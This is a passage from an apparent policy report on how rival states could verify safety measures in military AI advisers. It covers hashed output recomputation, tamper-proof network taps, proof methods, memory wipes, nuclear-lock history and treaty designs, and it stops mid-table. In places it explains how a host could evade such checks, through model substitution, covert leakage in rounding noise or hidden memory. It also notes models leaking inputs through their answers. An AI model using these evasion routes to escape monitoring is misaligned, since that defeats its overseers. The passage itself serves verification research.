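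#### Matching the tested model to the one in use

The evidence so far covers only the copy in the neutral data centre. To let the rival check that officers use the same model, the host lets monitoring devices record a commitment to everything that enters and leaves the adviser's machines. The rival later picks some of these records at random. The host brings the original inputs and outputs to the neutral data centre, which runs the committed weights on the same inputs and compares the results. If officers had been using a different model, some outputs should not match.

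Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the rival has a 96% chance of exposing a host that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But if the host switched models for only one record in a million, perhaps during a crisis, the rival would have about a 0.3% chance of catching it with the same number of checks. A weapons adviser may produce few enough outputs for the rival to check them all, but only after the event.

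The 3,200 figure comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitoring device designed for two sides that do not trust each other's chips. The device sits on every line between a data centre and the outside world. A processor that the rival trusts computes the hashes and sends them out through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which contains no software that either side could corrupt, gives the host a copy of the signal so the host can check that only the expected hashes leave.

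The device must also stop the host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It overwrites the fields in each data packet that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry one either. Some of these fields need random values, and whoever chose the values could use them to communicate. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two.

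One large gap remains because rounding differences between runs can make the same model give slightly different outputs to the same input, and a host could hide information in these differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A single AI weapons adviser could leak much less because it produces far fewer tokens. Software that makes outputs exactly repeatable would largely close the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released some. The device itself is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

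#### The price of a purely mathematical proof

Cryptography could in theory replace both the sealed chip and the neutral data centre. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The host could use one to prove that an output came from the committed weights while keeping those weights on its own machines.

General-purpose proofs of this family add at least 1,000 times the original computation, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 3,200 sampled outputs would take one machine 33 days, and leading models are much larger. Anchuri and colleagues still considered full proofs infeasible for large models. Related methods,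 which run a model on data that stays encrypted throughout, take hundreds of seconds per token, according to Duddu and He (2026) in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a cheaper check that takes milliseconds. A neural network computes its output through layers of intermediate values, each of which depends on values in the layer before:

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

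Here *a*ⱼ is one of these values, the *a*ᵢ are the values that feed into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are weights and φ is a fixed function. The host commits to all the values in a run. The rival then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the equation at each point along it. A host that had used a substantially different model would need to invent values that satisfied the equation along most paths. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of faking the values failed.

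This method is fast, but it has two weaknesses in the weapons example. It is not zero-knowledge, because the rival sees some of the values. Its formal guarantee also applies only when the substituted model behaves very differently from the approved one. An adviser that had lost its refusal training might behave almost exactly like the approved one until someone sent it a forged order.

#### Updates and undeclared systems

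Every update to the weights changes their hash, so the host has to submit a new commitment and repeat the test before the new model enters service. If it skips this, the sampled outputs should eventually stop matching those of the committed model. Repeating the sealed test is less burdensome for the host than a visit by inspectors, but the rival still learns how often the host changes its model.

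None of these steps would reveal a second adviser that the host never declared. In known data centres, power readings can help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Elsewhere, the rival has to rely on chip sales records, whistleblowers and its own intelligence. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for large-scale computing, but one working copy of a weapons adviser may need only a few chips.

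| Step | Question it helps to answer | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights and code | None alone; groundwork for the later steps | The hash function |
| Run the agreed test in a sealed environment | Is the measure present? Does it work? | The chip's manufacturer; the guards of the neutral data centre; the test program |
| Attest the result | Confirms which model and which test produced the answers above | The manufacturer's signing keys |
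| Recompute sampled outputs | Is the tested system the one in use? Does the measure survive updates? | That the taps cover every link; the neutral data centre |
| Account for the remaining chips | Are there undeclared systems without the measure? | Sensors, chip records and each side's own intelligence |

### Why a few bits can still matter

Rowstron limits leakage by restricting the number of questions, each of which has four possible answers. An answer therefore reveals at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions at most 80. That is tiny compared with a file of weights, and too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key.

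But the limit restricts only the quantity of information, and even a small amount can be valuable to a rival. Forty yes-or-no answers can single out one item from about a trillion. If the host's files contained the position of a hidden command post, 40 well-chosen questions could locate it to a patch of ground about 20 metres across, anywhere on Earth. Sometimes a single bit would be enough. For example, a rival planning an attack would badly want to know whether the adviser ever recommends firing on warning alone. The 80-bit limit also applies only to one session, and an agreement that covered every update would need many sessions.

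The obvious remedy is to agree on the questions beforehand, so that the auditor answers only questions such as whether the lock exists and whether any route leads around it. But the inspector could not then follow up on a suspicious answer. Agreeing beforehand is also harder for the refusal test, because the forged orders have to stay secret from the host. A dishonest rival could choose them so that the score revealed how the adviser treats a particular kind of target. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else, but they accept that such checks may never be perfect.

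Free-text answers would be riskier still. Duddu and He found that a model can leak sensitive inputs through its answers even when it runs inside a sealed environment. They reduced the leakage by training the model to withhold the inputs and adding a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. A filter that permits only four words is easier for two hostile states to check than these measures.

### What the pilots have shown so far

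Engineers have begun to build parts of the chain. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design is assembling a pilot of the recomputation step on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks a model's outputs while tolerating small numerical differences. The announcement, from the second half of 2026, gives no results.

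Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports results on a supporting problem, how to prove that a machine's memory is empty. An inspector may want this proof because a host could keep an undeclared model in the memory of a declared machine. The inspector sends a starting number, and the machine computes a long series of values from it until they fill its memory. The inspector then asks for values from random locations and allows too little time to recompute them. A machine that answers correctly must have been storing the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

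Amodo Design estimates, by extrapolating from tests on H200 hardware, that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them, mainly because disks write slowly. The firm corrected an earlier version of the analysis, which had left out part of a security requirement. It hopes to reduce the memory it cannot wipe to less than one gibibyte, but that much could still hold a compressed model of about two billion weights. Such a model would be far smaller than a leading one, though perhaps large enough for a narrow task. A military would also be reluctant to switch off an AI system that advises on weapons for a day to prove that it held nothing else.

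The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a trial closer to the joint one suggested in the previous section. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips between them, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for ordinary work. Lucid is fitting the servers with equipment to check where the computing takes place, how the operator uses it and which model is loaded. The institute will then organise attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and both will publish the results whether or not the system withstands them. Lucid's targets over 18 months include estimating computing from power readings to within 10% and detecting any unauthorised movement of the chips.

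The project has no results yet, and even complete success would leave much unresolved. The institute is a willing host, whereas the host in a treaty might be the main party trying to cheat. None of the three claims is about a lock or a refusal, although confirming which model is loaded would help to check that the adviser in service is the one that was tested. Lucid Computing itself says that the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports that Amodo, in assessing the wider field, rates work on recomputation server security, tap installation and physical protection as not on track.

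### Foreign chips, closed networks and weapons

The prototypes in *Attestable Audits* and *Agentic Witnessing*, like the system Duddu and He propose, depend on a chip manufacturer that everybody trusts. Rival states may not have one. China would have to trust that an American chip designer had not given Washington secret access, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese designer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. But this puts the secrets in several sealed environments, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights.

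Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that such trust will not exist. Each side treats every processor it did not make as hostile, even after inspecting it. Important calculations run on several machines from different sources, which check one another, and both sides need to trust only simple components such as optical splitters. Cankaya argues that the inspector has the advantage, because a state cheating in secret has to evade every check every time. Cankaya asks security experts to find mistakes in the draft.

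Avoiding trusted chips requires more physical supervision. Cankaya's design needs continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and what they touch, sensors for stray radio or acoustic signals, and random inspections of the equipment. This replaces the risk that a chip leaks the host's secrets with the risk that a guard or a sensor does. A host may find it easier to admit a guard who watches cables than an inspector who reads code, but the pessimists' objection still partly holds because the host must let a foreigner into a secret site.

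Even an honest host would sometimes fail a check, because a mismatch can come from a stray particle flipping a bit in memory as well as from a swapped model. Cankaya warns that a cheating host could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, but a rival that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to agree in advance how much more the host must disclose after each unexplained failure.

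Classified military networks have no connection to the public internet, but the rival still has to receive the hashes. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, and isolated machines do the checking. This protects the content, but the rival can still see when hashes arrive, and a burst of them at three in the morning would suggest that officers were consulting the adviser. The host could send hashes in fixed daily batches, but then the rival could take up to a day longer to discover a violation.

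The site itself may be secret too. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment so that inspectors see less of it, which is hard to do with a command post. As a topic for further research, they raise the possibility of putting military data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the host moves them to undisclosed locations.

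*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Commercial providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them, but the paper rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself, which is the kind of host the weapons example assumes.

Harack and colleagues are most doubtful about weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Mobile devices are technically harder to monitor than data centres, and governments are especially unwilling to let a rival near the ones that carry weapons. How well the weapons adviser could be verified depends on where it runs. If it runs in a large data centre and sends its advice over a network, most of the chain could eventually apply to it. If it runs on a submarine or inside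 a missile launcher, a rival could still confirm in a neutral data centre that a certain model refuses forged orders, but would have little way to confirm that this model was the one on board. Two states could agree to keep all such advisers in monitored data centres, but their commanders would risk losing access to them if an enemy cut the connection.

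## The view that states should share safety measures without checking their use

Some scholars argue that if a state already wants its weapons under control, its rival may only need to explain how a good safety measure works and may not need to inspect the weapons. A submarine commander, for example, has at least as much reason as any foreign inspector to want an AI adviser that rejects forged orders.

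The main precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States described the idea to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s without arranging to check whether the Soviets adopted it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this episode with three later ones. He attributes Washington's decisions to share some locks and withhold others largely to how complex the locks were.

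### When a state would adopt the measure anyway

Whether sharing a safety measure is enough depends on what a state gains by leaving it out. Two games with invented payoffs illustrate this. In each, states A and B separately decide whether to adopt the measure. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

In the first game, the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, as might be true of a lock that stops a rogue officer and causes almost no delay.

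| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If state B adopts the safety measures, state A gets a payoff of 3 by adopting them and 2 by not adopting them. If B does not adopt them, A gets 2 by adopting them and 1 by not adopting them. A should therefore adopt them whether or not B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither state needs to inspect the other.

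With the same numbers, a state might give a safety measure away. Suppose A has the measure and B doesn't know how to build it, so both get 2. If A explains it, B adopts it and both get 3. A gains 1 by helping its rival, so it would withhold the explanation only if giving it exposed secrets worth more than 1.

In the second game, skipping the measure gives a state an edge, perhaps because its weapons then react faster.

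| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by skipping the measure whatever B does, since A gets 4 instead of 3 if B adopts it and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both skip it and get 1, although each would get 3 if both adopted it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Explaining the measure doesn't help, because both states already understand it.

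Inspection can change the result, as in the earlier example of a state tempted to cheat. If the other state drops its own measure whenever inspectors catch a cheater, the cheater gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worse for a state than complying once the chance of detection exceeds one third.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* draws a similar distinction for developers who want their AI systems to settle disputes without fighting. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other, so neither has much reason to break an agreement and no monitoring is needed. The two sides may still argue over which agreement to make, and each may hold out for the one it prefers. The first game above is easier because neither state has to wait for the other or bargain with it.

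The Center on Long-Term Risk also points out that real governments are not single actors with fixed preferences. They may back out of an agreement when they have to pay for it, and new leaders may value it more or less than their predecessors did.

The three protections in the weapons example probably belong to different games. A tamper-evident log causes little delay and helps a government investigate its own accidents, so it looks like the first game. Refusal training is less clear, because a commander may fear that the adviser will reject a genuine order in wartime. The two-person lock could move from one game to the other. In peacetime it adds only a few seconds and protects against a rogue officer, but in a crisis that delay might seem decisive. American B-1 bomber crews on alert took off with the PALs on their weapons already unlocked, although they still needed another code to release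 the weapons.

### A lock simple enough for a speech

PALs began with American worries about allies. Around 1960 an inspection team in Europe found aircraft ready for take-off with American nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield the only American control was a young sentry with a carbine. He planned to shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

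A 1961 American memo described a two-part prototype lock. The crew would enter a code at an accessible point on the weapon. A small receiver deep inside would keep the arming circuits disconnected until it received the right code.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Listeners only needed to understand that a warhead could contain a switch and that the government could keep the code from the crew. Soviet engineers could then build their own version with their own parts. The economist Thomas Schelling later remarked that, given the concept, "a 12-year-old could comprehend the mechanics within minutes". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on Ding's account of the episode and notes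 that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Both sides also had an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

It is much harder to establish what the Soviets did with the idea. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet weapons at first had no blocking devices of this kind, which came "much later". Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviets had no PALs of their own and relied on people watching other people. American officials approached Moscow about the technology in 1971 and found no interest. But the retired Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov implied that the Soviets had some sort of technical controls at some point.

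Any American belief that the Soviets had adopted PALs would therefore have had to depend on testimony of this kind. Podvig's description of Soviet launch procedures relies heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich and a 2002 interview, both from about forty years after McNaughton's speech. The speech gave the United States no right to look inside a Soviet warhead, and nothing in this record suggests that Americans inspected a Soviet lock.

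The Soviet Union controlled its weapons in other ways. It kept most early warheads in separate storage, and from 1958 a special directorate of the defence ministry looked after them. The missile system it developed later could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime unless the national leadership had first issued a preliminary command to connect the system. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. An American inspector searching for coded locks in 1965 might have found none and wrongly concluded that nobody controlled the weapons.

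Moscow did not try to explain these procedures to Washington, and Podvig thinks an explanation might not have worked. Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Sharing a safety measure without checking its use has the same weakness. It may help a rival prevent accidents, but the state that shared it still can't tell whether a sudden launch by that rival would be a mistake.

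The Americans were also slow to use PALs, which they had invented, and their armed forces resisted them for years. In 1974, when two NATO allies fought each other, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and fitting them took another two years. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, the unlocking code at American missile silos was eight zeros for a time, though the Air Force denies this. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

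This history is a problem for the first game, which treats each state as one player. A president may want a lock that the officers responsible for readiness see as a nuisance. If one state explains the lock to a rival, the rival's leaders and officers may still disagree about whether to use it.

### Locks built into the weapon

A thief could bypass a simple lock, so from 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked on a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later PALs accepted several different codes, so that one transmission could unlock a group of weapons. They could also permanently disable a weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass.

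An engineer explaining why nobody can bypass such a lock may have to reveal which circuits matter, where they are and how to make the weapon fail. The recipient also needs practical knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which designs look promising but don't work. Engineers usually pass this on by working together, which gives each side more chances to learn things it shouldn't. Ding argues that rivals can therefore share complex safety technology only where their scientists already know and trust one another.

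China, which Ding studies from 1990 to 1999, is the first of two cases in which the United States refused to help. The Tiananmen crisis of 1989 had exposed tensions between China's leaders and parts of its army, and officials in both countries worried about control of China's nuclear weapons. According to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos employee who visited Chinese nuclear sites for decades, Chinese scientists asked in the early 1990s for help with older types of PAL, which the United States never gave.

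American officials were unsure how to explain their current locks without revealing too much about their weapons. American and Chinese scientists also had little shared experience. A Sandia laboratory scientist recalled that Chinese colleagues had confused PALs with a different technique. Sig Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, considered exchanges with China riskier than those with Russia, because China had a less advanced programme and stood to learn more.

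None of this fully explains why the United States also withheld the older locks, which were probably little more sensitive than the idea in McNaughton's speech. Politics may be the better explanation, since cooperation with China met strong opposition inside the US government. The two countries' laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material in storage, and built a demonstration site in Beijing with cameras, encrypted locks and bar codes, none of which had to be connected to a warhead. Even so, the exchange ended after a congressional committee alleged in 1999 that it had helped China steal weapons secrets. Later reviews disputed many of the committee's claims.

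Ding's second example of a refusal to share is the United States' dealings with Pakistan from 1998 to 2003. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might steal one. The United States helped to improve security around the weapons but again withheld PALs. It faced a legal difficulty as well as a technical one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries such as Pakistan to acquire nuclear weapons or control over them.

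Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. This fear is hard to dismiss with a complex PAL, because the device already contains a mechanism for ruining the weapon, and the recipient has to trust that no secret signal can set it off.

The US-Russian Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which Ding follows from 1994 to 2007, went better. Weapons scientists from both countries worked together on TOBOS, an automated system that monitored the location and condition of nuclear weapons at Russian sites. The system connected to the warheads, so the work came close to sensitive parts of their design.

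Participants credited their success to years of earlier contact. The Americans often helped by telling the Russians that a particular approach would not work, without saying what they had done themselves. This protected American designs and left the Russians with a system they had built and could trust. The exchange later lapsed as costs rose and relations worsened.

Ding's four cases support the idea that complexity and trust matter, but they can't show how much each mattered, because Russia's programme was more advanced than China's and Pakistan's legal position differed from both. The refusal to share even old PALs with China also shows that a simple technology can be politically impossible to share.

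### Which AI safety measures could be published

Jason Matheny, who became president of RAND in 2022, has called for a permissive action link (PAL) for AI. The closest equivalent in the weapons example is the two-person lock. A state could publish the lock's basic design in a few pages, and a rival could write its own code and choose its own hardware. The tamper-evident log would be just as easy to publish, because it relies on hashes that programmers everywhere already use.

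Cryptographers have shown that openness can also reduce the fear of backdoors. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, opened a contest to design a new encryption standard. Researchers from any country could submit a design and look for faults in the others. The winner now protects data around the world. Anyone may read its design, and its security depends on keeping the keys secret. A published lock for AI systems could work in the same way, although each state would still want to hide exactly how the lock connects to a particular weapon.

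Refusal training has more in common with the later PALs. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that human judges prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects capability externalities. A state that shared a better version of the method might help its rival build a more capable weapons adviser as well as a safer one. It might also have to share its sensitive examples of forged orders.

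Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of safety research in which rivals could cooperate. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | What rivals might work on together | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm claims about a system, such as how much computing power it used | Exposure of hardware secrets; a hidden flaw that lets its author fake compliance |
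| Protocols | Safety procedures, definitions of an AI incident, standards for protecting weights | States pushing standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and testing software | Use of the same tools to build dangerous systems; tampering |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves | Test methods that also improve the model; secret knowledge in the questions |

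They judge the first two areas easier than the last two. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Evaluations are harder because testers looking for a model's most dangerous abilities have to draw out its best performance, and the methods for doing that can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products.

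The study deals with the risks of cooperation and leaves open how much safety each kind would add. Its conclusion also brings the sharing view closer to the view that compliance can be proved without disclosure, because rivals could develop verification tools together long before either agreed to let the other use them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults.

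Personal contacts mattered greatly in the exchange with Russia, and they already exist in open AI research. American and Chinese scientists co-write more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. But these researchers are mostly academics working on publishable problems. The engineers who build classified weapons advisers are unlikely to know their foreign counterparts, so in sharing the more complex measures, their position may be closer to China's in the 1990s than to Russia's.

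### Exchanging test results

States could also exchange the results of evaluating and red teaming their military AI, as *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposes. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. The paper presents the exchange as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a state's behaviour easier to predict and that the state can withdraw at any time.

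The test results would describe what a model does without revealing much about how its developers built it. Governments could start by swapping reports or running joint exercises in which each side watches a model respond under controlled conditions. If trust grew, they might exchange the testers' prompts and information about the training data. Two of the proposal's four contributors worked at OpenAI. The proposal would bring AI companies and academics into exchanges once reserved for defence ministries.

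If a malfunction looked like an attack, a state that had already disclosed the fault behind it could more credibly claim that it was an accident. Suppose a government had told its rival that its AI adviser sometimes mistakes satellite launches for missiles. If the adviser later raised a false alarm after a satellite launch, the rival would have some reason to believe the government's explanation.

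A rival could exploit what it learns, as it could with other test results. A government might report a fault without revealing the inputs that trigger it, but this would make the warning vaguer and the later excuse less convincing. The government could also disclose minor faults and hide serious ones. Shoker and colleagues accept that testing gives only a partial view of a large model, because nobody can try every prompt.

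As an example of a successful exchange, Shoker and colleagues note that Russia continued to share information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine. That information is easier to check than AI test results would be. American satellites can see a missile launch, so Washington would probably notice if Russia gave it false information, but it has no comparable way to see whether a secret model failed a test. Shoker and colleagues suggest starting with the countries that have signed an American declaration on responsible military AI. That would give governments some practice, but China answered the declaration with its own initiative.

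### Wider deployment and unseen cheating

A safety measure may encourage a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid. If a measure halves the chance that any one AI system will act without authority, but the government then deploys three times as many systems, the expected number of such incidents rises by half. A government might also give an AI adviser it believes is safe more influence over decisions, so that each remaining failure does more damage.

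The history of PALs gives this objection some support. The US armed forces eventually accepted the locks partly because the locks let them disperse nuclear weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them. The effect on overall safety is hard to judge, because dispersal may deter a surprise attack by making the weapons harder to destroy, but it also creates more places where something can go wrong. A state that shares an AI safety measure cannot control what its rival does with the extra confidence.

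A state that shares a measure without checking its use also cannot know whether the rival installed it properly. Even an honest government can make mistakes, such as leaving a way around the lock. This may be tolerable for a measure like the log, because a rival that wants the benefit has good reason to install it correctly.

Sharing offers much less protection when the measure slows a weapon down. A government could adopt a published lock in good faith and still remove it in a crisis. The other side might fear this, even if it never happened, and remove its own lock first.

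## The view that development should be limited or pooled because safety cannot be certified

A state that shares a safety measure with a rival cannot tell whether the rival still uses it, so some researchers would rather regulate something easier to observe. One proposal limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Another puts the most advanced AI in a single international project, so that no state has a secret system of that kind that its rivals would need to check.

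### Why a computing limit stands in for a safety case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, warns that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Two of its researchers wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which examines how states could verify that nobody carries out a training run above an agreed size. They suggest that an ideal agreement might instead require developers to get international approval for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to design a treaty around such arguments, so they use the amount of computing as a proxy for danger.

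A developer can base a safety case on four kinds of argument: that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it can be trusted to behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. In the weapons example, the two-person lock would support the argument from control, and the refusal training the argument from trust. A safety case applies only to a stated use, so a case for an adviser that helps officers plan exercises would not cover the same model advising on a launch.

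The report's appendix describes how an overseer could check that a developer follows an approved safety case. The checks would rely mostly on tools discussed earlier, such as recomputation, sealed hardware and monitored data centres. Until those are ready, inspectors would have to read the code. The overseer would also have to make sure nobody develops AI without a safety case.

The two researchers expect this approach to work if engineers finish the tools. But it would show only that the developer did what the safety case describes. Somebody still has to judge whether a system built that way is safe, and a rival that doubts the argument for refusal training will gain little from proof that the developer carried out the training exactly as described. Inspectors checking a computing limit, by contrast, only have to count operations.

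### The draft agreement

The institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. So they limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and describe these limits as guesses for negotiators to revise.

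| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Some models that were already public in 2025 exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. To enforce the limits, states would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper limit.

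Between the two thresholds, the draft requires more access than many schemes for certifying safety. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. The developer would report all its code and training data, and the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Under the draft, inspectors may not carry data away, and no party will gain access to another's models. But the technical body must also pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Negotiators would have to reconcile these clauses before any defence ministry trained a model under them.

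### Military sites and secret projects

For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but insist that somebody must still verify that military and intelligence data centres are not doing prohibited work. They leave the method to later negotiation, and worry that different rules for different sites may look unfair.

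A state could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But every member of an executive council would have to consent to each inspection, and the first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft encourages, or on threats.

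Hidden chips are easier to find in large numbers. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. By their figures, 1,000 chips could pass the upper threshold in 12 days, and 100 could in about four months. They point out that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through suppliers who kept records. But they also estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, and ordinary sales records would not include those chips.

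A state might also divide a large training run among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about six megawatts, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have capacity for more than ten megawatts. Because such sites would be hard to pick out by satellite, the report recommends tracking chips from the factory instead.

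### A single international project

A limit on training leaves the chips with states and companies, so inspectors have to keep checking how the chips are used. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring. If one international body controlled the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, nobody would have to examine a state's training runs and decide which were allowed. States might still write code and analyse data, but they could not build the most advanced systems without the monopoly. The body would probably have to control the supply of advanced chips and track where they went.

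The idea comes from the early nuclear age. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. The consultants first studied inspection and unanimously rejected it as the sole safeguard, partly because inspectors would have to judge whether a nation wanted its plants for power or for bombs (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

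Inspection also faced severe practical difficulties. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments. Inspectors would need to understand the work as well as the operators did, but few people with such skills would want a career of looking for other people's bad faith. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and might fail to recognise a new kind of factory.

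*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own and run everything intrinsically dangerous, including uranium mines and the reactors that made plutonium. Inspection would remain essential, but the inspectors would have a much simpler job. They would not have to find out what each mine was for, as they would if nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Any national mine would be a violation, and its opening would be an early warning. The authority's scientists would also keep up with the field because they would be working in it.

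The American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan added that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Acheson's committee had pointed out that Barnard and colleagues did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority opened, and that they left the date to the US government.

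The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before international control began. It also refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign control over its industry. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and tested one in 1949.

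The plan would have made inspection simpler, but it failed over what would happen before it took effect. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had the only bombs. An AI monopoly would raise the same difficulty if one country were ahead when negotiations began. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the plan's failure counts against the idea, but think AI may be better suited to a monopoly because its development already tends to concentrate in a few hands. For example, if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop trying to catch up.

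The comparison with uranium is weaker in one important respect, because the number of advanced chips needed for a given result keeps falling. Physicists in 1946 could say with confidence that nobody would make a bomb without uranium, and advanced chips are just as necessary for the largest training runs today.

### What happens to the five questions

Both proposals make some of the overseer's five questions easier, mostly by asking them about fewer systems.

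| Question | Limit on training | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|
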